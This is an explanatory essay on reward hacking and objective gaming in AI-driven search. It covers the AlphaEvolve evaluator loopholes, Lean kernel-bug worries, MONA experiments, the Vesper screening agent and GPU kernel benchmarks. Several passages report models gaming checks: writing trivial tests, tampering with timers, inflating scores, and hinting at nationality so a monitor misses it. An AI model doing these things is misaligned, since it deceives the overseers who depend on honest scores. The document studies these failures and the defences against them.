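
A computer can calculate this score exactly for a step function, which has a constant height on each of many equal strips. As t changes, the integral rises and falls in straight lines, so its maximum lies at one of a finite number of known points. If the heights are whole numbers, the calculation needs no rounding.

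### Loopholes in numerical checks

Many of the evaluators in the study were not exact, and Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited the resulting loopholes. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a rule only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere, such as "this function is never negative". Others arose because the evaluator relied on the answers of a cheap, unreliable language model.

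For example, suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but miss one that oscillates faster. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring each candidate to be written in a form that makes its sign obvious. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 can be written as (x − 1)² + 1, which can never be negative because a square is never negative.

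Rounding creates a similar loophole in packing problems, where the aim is to fit circles into a box. If the evaluator ignores overlaps of up to a millionth, a search can raise its score slightly by making every circle overlap its neighbours by that amount. One remedy is to shrink every radius by a millionth before scoring, so that the score reflects a valid packing.

Testing particular numbers leaves more unchecked when a claim covers infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find Kakeya sets with as few points as possible. A Kakeya set is a set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. The evaluator tried each program on many large prime grid sizes, but a program could do well on all of those and fail on an untested size.

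The researchers therefore gave promising programs to Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. One of the new three-dimensional sets, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The researchers compared such formulas with the sizes they had computed, and in one case they used another system, AlphaProof, to turn the proof into code that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

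Even when results can be checked exactly, what the search finds can depend on what researchers tell the system. In a related problem about Nikodym sets, where every point of a grid must have a line through it whose other points all belong to the set, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q of the grid's q² points. After the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it found sets that did so. The objective was the same, and both results were valid. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rose from about 94,000 to about a million.

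### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems can't be settled by having a program test a single object. Mathematicians can instead write a *formal proof*, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most widely used software for this, has a large shared library called Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems can be used in new proofs.

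Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "a is even" means that there is a whole number m with a = m + m. Given a = m + m and b = n + n, the proof must supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. Lean can confirm that m + n works from the rules of addition, but it rejects a proof that supplies m × n because the equation doesn't follow. Long proofs consist of many such steps.

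Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the *kernel* does the final checking. Other software may help write a proof, but the proof counts only if the kernel accepts it, so its author can be careless or not even understand Lean. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) cites a solution to a $1,000 prize problem, for which the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

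Lean restricts the form of a proof, since it rejects even a correct argument written in ordinary English. But it doesn't limit how anyone searches for the proof or which ideas the proof uses.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner reports that people found few serious bugs for many years, but that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and several turned up in a short time. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Coding agents, by contrast, have often exploited ordinary test suites without being asked. Finding a kernel bug is probably much harder than copying expected answers into a program, but it may become easier as models improve.

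One defence against bugs in a proof checker is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner also wrote `con-leche`, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes the usual axioms of set theory.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The largest test of this approach so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. Reading the code at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

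The organisations behind Lean certified the proof the next day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), lists four criteria that each rule out a different kind of false success.

| What could have been wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis | They used the version in Mathlib, which experts had already examined |
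| The code might not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code might prove some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with the Mathlib version |
| A step might be invalid, or a checker faulty | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

They also ran the checkers on an export that records the proof's steps and contains no executable code. This prevents interference from Lean files, which can contain code that runs during compilation and could in principle tamper with a checker on the same machine.

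Another way to cheat is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore lists every axiom behind the result, and there are only the three standard ones. One independent checker, `nanoda`, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

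This case comes very close to objective-only control. Nobody needed to know how Alpöge and Claude had searched, how many attempts had failed or why the proof works. People did have to prepare the check carefully, but most of that work was already done and can be reused for other theorems.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition names three choices and gives a required answer for each, and at least one of the three must match. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no method is fundamentally faster, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many results about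 how hard other problems are relied on this conjecture.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n)) steps,

where O stands for an unspecified constant. As n grows, log log n / √log n falls towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c. OpenAI also published a Lean proof, though of a slightly weaker bound.

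Humans were even less involved in the search that produced Anthropic's algorithm. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This result also has a Lean proof.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof and that other copies of the same models reviewed it. This matters little for the validity of the proof, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the code. But AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one, as Anthropic acknowledges in its paper, which Novaknown quotes. The objection has more force here, because no kernel can do this comparison and two copies of a model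 may well make the same mistake.

Szeider, who is outside OpenAI, examined the formal statement of OpenAI's proof. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* reports Szeider's finding that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The formula suggests why, because the factor in front of n shrinks slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the factor is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶.

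The algorithm fully achieves its objective, since the hypothesis concerns what happens as n grows without limit. But it wouldn't help someone who wanted a faster program for real puzzles, because the formal statement being proved did not require practical speed.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A sound check does not help solve the rest, but it ensures that failed attempts do no damage, because nobody has to accept them.

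According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the others because of a sign error, which a human reader can easily miss but Lean would have rejected.

Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found so far. The lack of a Lean proof is weak evidence that a result is wrong. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), from the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example from a famous short proof. One step requires only that a computer can carry out some simple operations on bit strings in a reasonable time. This is so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof didn't mention it, but proving it in Lean is very laborious.

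Even when a paper comes with Lean code, its main theorem may not have been checked. Among 290 OpenAI results with code, the Xena Project found about 38 (13%) where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but readers who see "checked in Lean" may assume that it does.

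### Whether the statement is the intended one

The formal statement serves as the objective in a proof search. If the statement doesn't capture what people meant, a valid proof of it is another case of a high score without the intended result.

Faulty definitions can make a statement far too easy to prove. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. If someone defines an object so strictly that nothing fits, Lean will accept proofs of almost anything about it. A search that tries thousands of proofs would probably find this shortcut, since it is much easier than the real problem.

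Checking the statement is still a much smaller problem than checking a whole design. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib takes up a few lines, and experts have already studied it, though no one has a proof. Statements about running time need more care because they must formally define a computer and how to count its steps. In both cases, people can examine the statement once, before the search starts, and its length doesn't grow with the number of candidates or the length of the proof.

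### Whether anyone understands the proof

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without explaining why. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

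The same gap exists for the new results. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". But people can catch up. Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that the hypothesis is false, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand why. AlphaEvolve's constructions have also led to human work, including two papers by Terence Tao, one of the study's authors.

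Institutions have begun to test separately whether researchers understand their work. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee thinks that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty recommends that hiring departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk.

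These rules show that experts no longer treat a correct proof as evidence that its author understands it. They don't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers, and they also serve to limit submissions.

Lack of understanding is less of a problem for control in mathematics than it would be elsewhere. A theorem is still true if nobody understands it, and it isn't a running system that someone might need to shut down. The harm is mostly to mathematics itself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Mathematicians also have concerns that no proof checker could address. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, they warned in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 that AI companies were using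 published research without consent and bypassing peer review.

### From theorems to the physical world

Some researchers hope to get guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. As with Lean, the AI system could come from any source, because people would rely on the proof instead of on the system's maker.

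The main objection is that nobody has an exact model of the world. A theorem about whole numbers applies to the numbers themselves, but a theorem about a robot applies only to the equations that describe it. If those equations leave something out, the robot can still hurt someone even though the proof is correct.

The reply is that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model. A model can instead give a range that is wide enough to include the truth. Consider a delivery robot that travels at speed v, reacts within r seconds and can slow down by at least a metres per second every second. It will stop within

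v × r + v²/(2a) metres.

At 10 metres per second, with r = 0.1 and a = 5, the stopping distance is 11 metres. The calculation doesn't require the exact grip of the tyres, as long as the brakes are at least as good as the model assumes. Engineers have long designed bridges and aircraft with safety margins of this kind.

The reply is convincing for this robot on a dry road. On ice, a might fall to 1, and the robot would need up to 51 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false, so the robot would also need a way to detect ice and slow down. As with inaccurate simulators, model errors can build up over time, so short-term guarantees are easier to trust.

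Proofs about social systems are harder still. To prove that a news recommender does not harm a community, people would first have to define harm mathematically. They would then need reliable limits on how millions of readers might react, including readers who change their behaviour because of the system. Limits wide enough to cover every plausible reaction would include some harmful ones for almost any recommendation, so a verifier that relied on those limits would reject nearly every useful system.

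## Trials of controls added to the objective

Few designs outside mathematics can be proved to satisfy everything people care about, so teams often have to work with an imperfect score. Researchers have tried adding controls to the generator, the choice of parents, what one generation passes to the next, and the score itself. These controls take computing time or human labour, or rule out good designs. To measure what a control achieves, researchers need to run the same system with and without it and compare the results on the intended goal. Comparing only the scores is misleading, because a control that stops reward hacking also removes the points that hacking had earned.

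### Rules that designs must satisfy

Constrained quality-diversity search adds a pass-or-fail rule to an archive of varied designs. The simplest version discards every design that breaks the rule. For example, a rule against toppling could discard a tall, light robot whose descendants would have included the fastest walker.

Another version keeps designs that break the rule in a second archive and ranks them by how close they come to satisfying it. They can become parents, but the search never returns them as results. The toppling robot would go into the second archive, and its shorter-legged offspring would enter the main one if it stayed upright. This preserves the line of descent but uses some testing time on the offspring of rule-breaking designs. If half of all parents come from the second archive, the main one supplies half as many as it otherwise would.

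Neither version prevents harm during the search if the evaluator has to run a robot to find out whether it topples. A height limit avoids this problem because a program can check it from the robot's description, without running the robot. But height is only a rough guide to toppling, so the limit would reject some stable robots and admit some unstable ones.

### Steps that an overseer approves in advance

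If the generator is a language model, people can also change how they train it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant for preventing reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

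r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The overseer, which can be a person or a model, must give this approval without seeing what the action leads to.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another when its program passed them. The table uses invented rewards to illustrate the incentive this created.

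| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct but trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. Under MONA, the first step gets a reward of 1 whether or not the tests are trivial, so training does not push the model towards them.

The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. The team trained ten models with each method and used the same rewards for both, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized.

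In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. The data were artificial, and nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

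This protection depends on how people construct the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval, the hints returned. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In design searches, one edit can be enough for a hack. For example, deleting one piece of code produced a nearly perfect score in the search for memory-compression programs.

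*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested whether a trained model could supply the approval. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world from the original study, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath trained one classifier to recognise intended behaviour and another to recognise hacking, and used the difference between their estimates as the approval.

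| Training method | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original team's released data. The third is Heath's best result with learned approval, after 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The short training may explain both the low rate of intended behaviour and the absence of hacking since, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

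### A second agent that screens parents

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that leaves the generator unrestricted. A coding agent writes each candidate program, and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars suspected hacks from becoming parents so that later generations do not inherit exploits that produce false scores.

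The test problem was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens. In some settings, the agents could look up the results of earlier attempts in a database. For each setting, the figures below give the average number of candidates over two runs and the best score from either run.

| Model and access to earlier results | Candidates flagged | Candidates with / without screening | Best valid score with / without screening |
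|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, access | 16.6% | 568 / 742 | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no access | 7.8% | 338 / 452 | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, access | 0% | 87 / 90 | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no access | 0% | 101 / 110 | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |

Without screening, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. The researchers removed all scores above 3 before reporting the best valid ones. Among the remaining scores, screening never improved the best one and lowered it in three of the four settings. These results don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that screening helped the stronger model. Screening also used tokens, which reduced the stronger model's output by about a quarter. With only two runs per setting, the small differences in score may be due to chance.

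For this problem, a line of mathematics could have caught the absurd scores. The circles have a total area of at most 1, so π times the sum of their squared radii is at most 1. For a given sum of squares, 26 radii have the largest total when they are all equal, which gives

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

An evaluator could reject anything higher and check directly that the circles fit, all without reading the code. A reviewer that reads code would be more useful on problems with no such check, but its judgments are also hardest to verify on those problems.

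Ishibashi and colleagues report how many programs the reviewer flagged, but not how often it missed a hack or flagged a legitimate program, and both errors matter. If 80 of 1,000 candidates are hacks, a reviewer that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate programs would flag 72 hacks and 46 legitimate programs, so 39% of the flagged programs would be legitimate. Eight hacks would still get through, and any of them could have the highest score.

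The researchers also conclude that more capable models hack more, but they compared only two models here. The weaker one produced no impossible scores even without screening, which fits the reviewer's finding of no hacks.

### People who judge which differences matter

People can also influence the choice of parents by deciding which designs compete with each other. In quality-diversity search guided by human feedback, they do this by judging which designs are similar. For example, they might look at three robots and choose which of the last two moves more like the first. A model learns from many such answers to place similar designs close together, and the search uses those positions to build its archive, so people don't have to define the kinds of design in advance.

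Using people's comparisons of designs gives them back some of the control they lose when a program such as AURORA chooses the categories automatically. At ten seconds each, 1,000 comparisons take less than three hours. But people can compare only the designs they have seen, and the search may later find new designs that the model places badly. If so, the team needs to collect more comparisons.

Human judgements of similarity don't show whether a score is genuine, so a robot that exploits a bug in the simulator can still get the top score in its part of the archive. The archive may limit the damage, though, because if people consider that robot's movement unlike walking, it won't displace the robots that really walk, and the search can keep producing new variants of them. An ordinary search for the highest score might have discarded all the walking robots.

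### Old scores that keep unsafe programs in use

An archive stores scores along with designs, and those scores can go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they do in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check whether an action is permitted before carrying it out. The starting programs were correct, and the main aim was to make them more efficient.

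A program can save money by remembering an earlier permission and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This works until the service introduces delegated permissions, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the token. The cheaper program then keeps acting after permission has been withdrawn, while the original program, which checks every time, remains correct. No earlier test could have revealed the problem, because the new rule did not exist yet.

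The researchers ran 72 searches with three language models and introduced such a rule after four generations. They varied whether the parents, the programs in use, or both had to pass the new tests. The table shows how many of the 72 searches ended with an unsafe program in use.

| Programs that had to pass the new tests | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
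| None | 22 | 23 |
| Parents only | 22 | 23 |
| Programs in use only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the parents did not change these counts. It gave the search safe programs to build on, but the system still used the old scores to choose which program to run. Retesting the program in use was the decisive step for safety.

A second experiment used parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the result does not depend only on a search procedure built for the study. In 22 of 48 searches, an unsafe program stayed in use because of old scores, even though every affected archive contained a correct alternative. All 22 failures involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate may be very different with other models. When the researchers updated the scores and continued the searches, none of the 48 ended with a program that was unsafe on the main tests. On new combinations of events, three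 searches ended with an unsafe program, compared with 25 under the old scores.

Rejecting bad edits doesn't necessarily restore safety either. If the current program and all its proposed replacements fail, many systems keep the current one. In 14 such cases across two models, this rule left the unsafe program running every time. Going back to the original program restored safety every time. But an old program is a safe fallback only if it passes the current tests, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that picks an earlier program passing those tests, or pauses if there is none.

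Repairs worked better when models edited the original program instead of the failed version. Three models started from the same 42 failed programs and edited either the failed version or the original. After six generations, 14 of the programs in use were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed version, compared with one when they had edited the original. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder.

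These controls still allowed useful improvement. In a larger set of 288 comparisons, searches that used full testing or returned to an earlier program that had passed ended with fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. The saving excludes the cost of testing. If a request costs 1 cent with the original program and 0.57 cents with the new one, testing that costs $43 pays for itself after 10,000 requests. The study also relied on accurate tests and a safe starting program, and many teams have neither.

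### Training for the worst plausible goal

Other researchers have tried to improve the objective itself. Liu and colleagues used their guarantee for roughly correct scores to develop a training method. It searches for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all goals that have a given correlation with the score on a trusted reference policy's behaviour.

Suppose policy A would score 10 points under one plausible goal and −20 under another, while policy B would score 6 and 4. The method selects B because its worst score, 4, is higher than A's. If the first goal turns out to be the right one, B scores 4 points less than A would have.

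The team compared its method with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but optimises a single score. In the table, zero is the reference policy's performance. The worst-case figures leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

| Task | True reward: ORPO | True reward: new method | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
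| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model training | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The worst case improved in all five tasks. The true reward rose in two of them but fell by 25% in traffic control, 27% in the tomato task and 35% in language model training. The new method's value therefore depends on how seriously people take the unlikely goals behind the worst-case figures. Teams also have to choose the correlation without knowing the true one.

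Controls can sacrifice less performance when more is known about the goal. Liu and colleagues tried a version that assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Its true reward was 16.5 in traffic control, close to ORPO's, and 3.7 in pandemic response, the highest of any method. But it lost much of its protection when they evaluated it against goals that included a feature missing from the training score.

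The method changes only the objective, but it works largely by keeping behaviour close to the reference policy. Like a quantilizer, it needs a trusted source of ordinary behaviour, and it penalises unfamiliar behaviour whether good or bad. The experiments involved policies learning fixed tasks, so the method's effect on a search for new designs is untested.

### Better measurement and run-time checks

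The best case for improving the score instead of limiting the generator comes from GPU kernels, where fake speed-ups had embarrassed earlier projects. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe Nvidia's collection of 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. For each task, they calculated the shortest time the chip could theoretically need. If M is this minimum, B is the time of a good existing kernel and T is the time of the new one, the score is

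(B − M) / [(T − M) + (B − M)].

Suppose the minimum is 50 microseconds and the existing kernel takes 100. A new kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1.

The minimum sets a highest plausible score, which many design problems lack. The team investigates any kernel that beats this score but doesn't automatically reject it, because the minimum is calculated only from the size of the inputs, and a legitimate kernel might run faster by exploiting patterns in the data.

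The evaluator also tests each kernel on several random inputs, runs it in a separate process and checks that the timing functions have not changed. A language model reads the code before it runs, and a person reviews any kernel that might become the new standard for comparison. The automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Most commonly, kernels calculated with less precision than the task required (259 kernels). Another 134 tampered with functions such as the timer.

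The agents still found fast kernels that passed the checks, with a median score of 0.732. Lin and colleagues give no error rates, so the 14.5% rejection rate may differ from the true rate of reward hacking.

The team put much of its work into finding faults in the objective before other people used it. They ran an AI agent on every proposed task and dropped those where the agent could score well by exploiting an ambiguity. This is a practical use of a search's ability to find loopholes, and it does not limit later designs.

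Even here, the team added controls beyond the score. The language model can reject a kernel in review because of how it is written. The evaluator also forbids multiple CUDA streams, which let a GPU work through several queues of tasks at once, because some kernels had used them to run work that the timer missed. This ban also rules out kernels that use streams legitimately. Lin and colleagues accept that loss because they expect large kernels to gain little from streams, but they did not measure the gain.

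### Do limits remove the best surprises?

The main objection to limits on generation is that people use these systems to find designs they would not have thought of, and a limit based on what people already understand may exclude those designs. Farquhar and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, MONA. Their example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it, so training with MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward is usually enough.

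The argument is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. None of the three tasks had a brilliant solution that the overseer could have missed. In the programming task, the only loss they measured was in the flawed score, and the programs themselves improved. The robust optimisation experiments are better evidence that caution can reduce true reward, but their results are averages over ordinary tasks and provide little evidence about rare discoveries.

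A limit on the generator can remove breakthroughs while barely changing the average quality of the candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a breakthrough, and a limit removes half of the breakthroughs without affecting anything else. The average would barely change, but the chance of finding at least one breakthrough in 10,000 tries would fall from 63% to 39%. Detecting this would take many complete searches on problems where surprising solutions exist. Two runs per setting are too few, and Vesper's circle problem is unsuitable because good packings were already known.

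Limits can also help a search find unusual designs, as the outer walls did for novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. But a rule that robots must stay upright would have excluded the six-legged robot that learned to walk on its elbows. Whether a limit helps depends on what it excludes, which people often can't know beforehand.

Controls on the release of designs largely avoid this problem, because they don't stop the search from exploring. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retested only the programs in use, the search kept building on unsafe parent programs, but none of the programs in use at the end was unsafe on the main tests, and only two of 72 were unsafe on the new combinations of events. A team can therefore let a search pass through designs it would never release, as long as testing them does no harm. If a test could injure someone or damage a live system, the team has to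 stop dangerous candidates before they run, and may lose some good designs.
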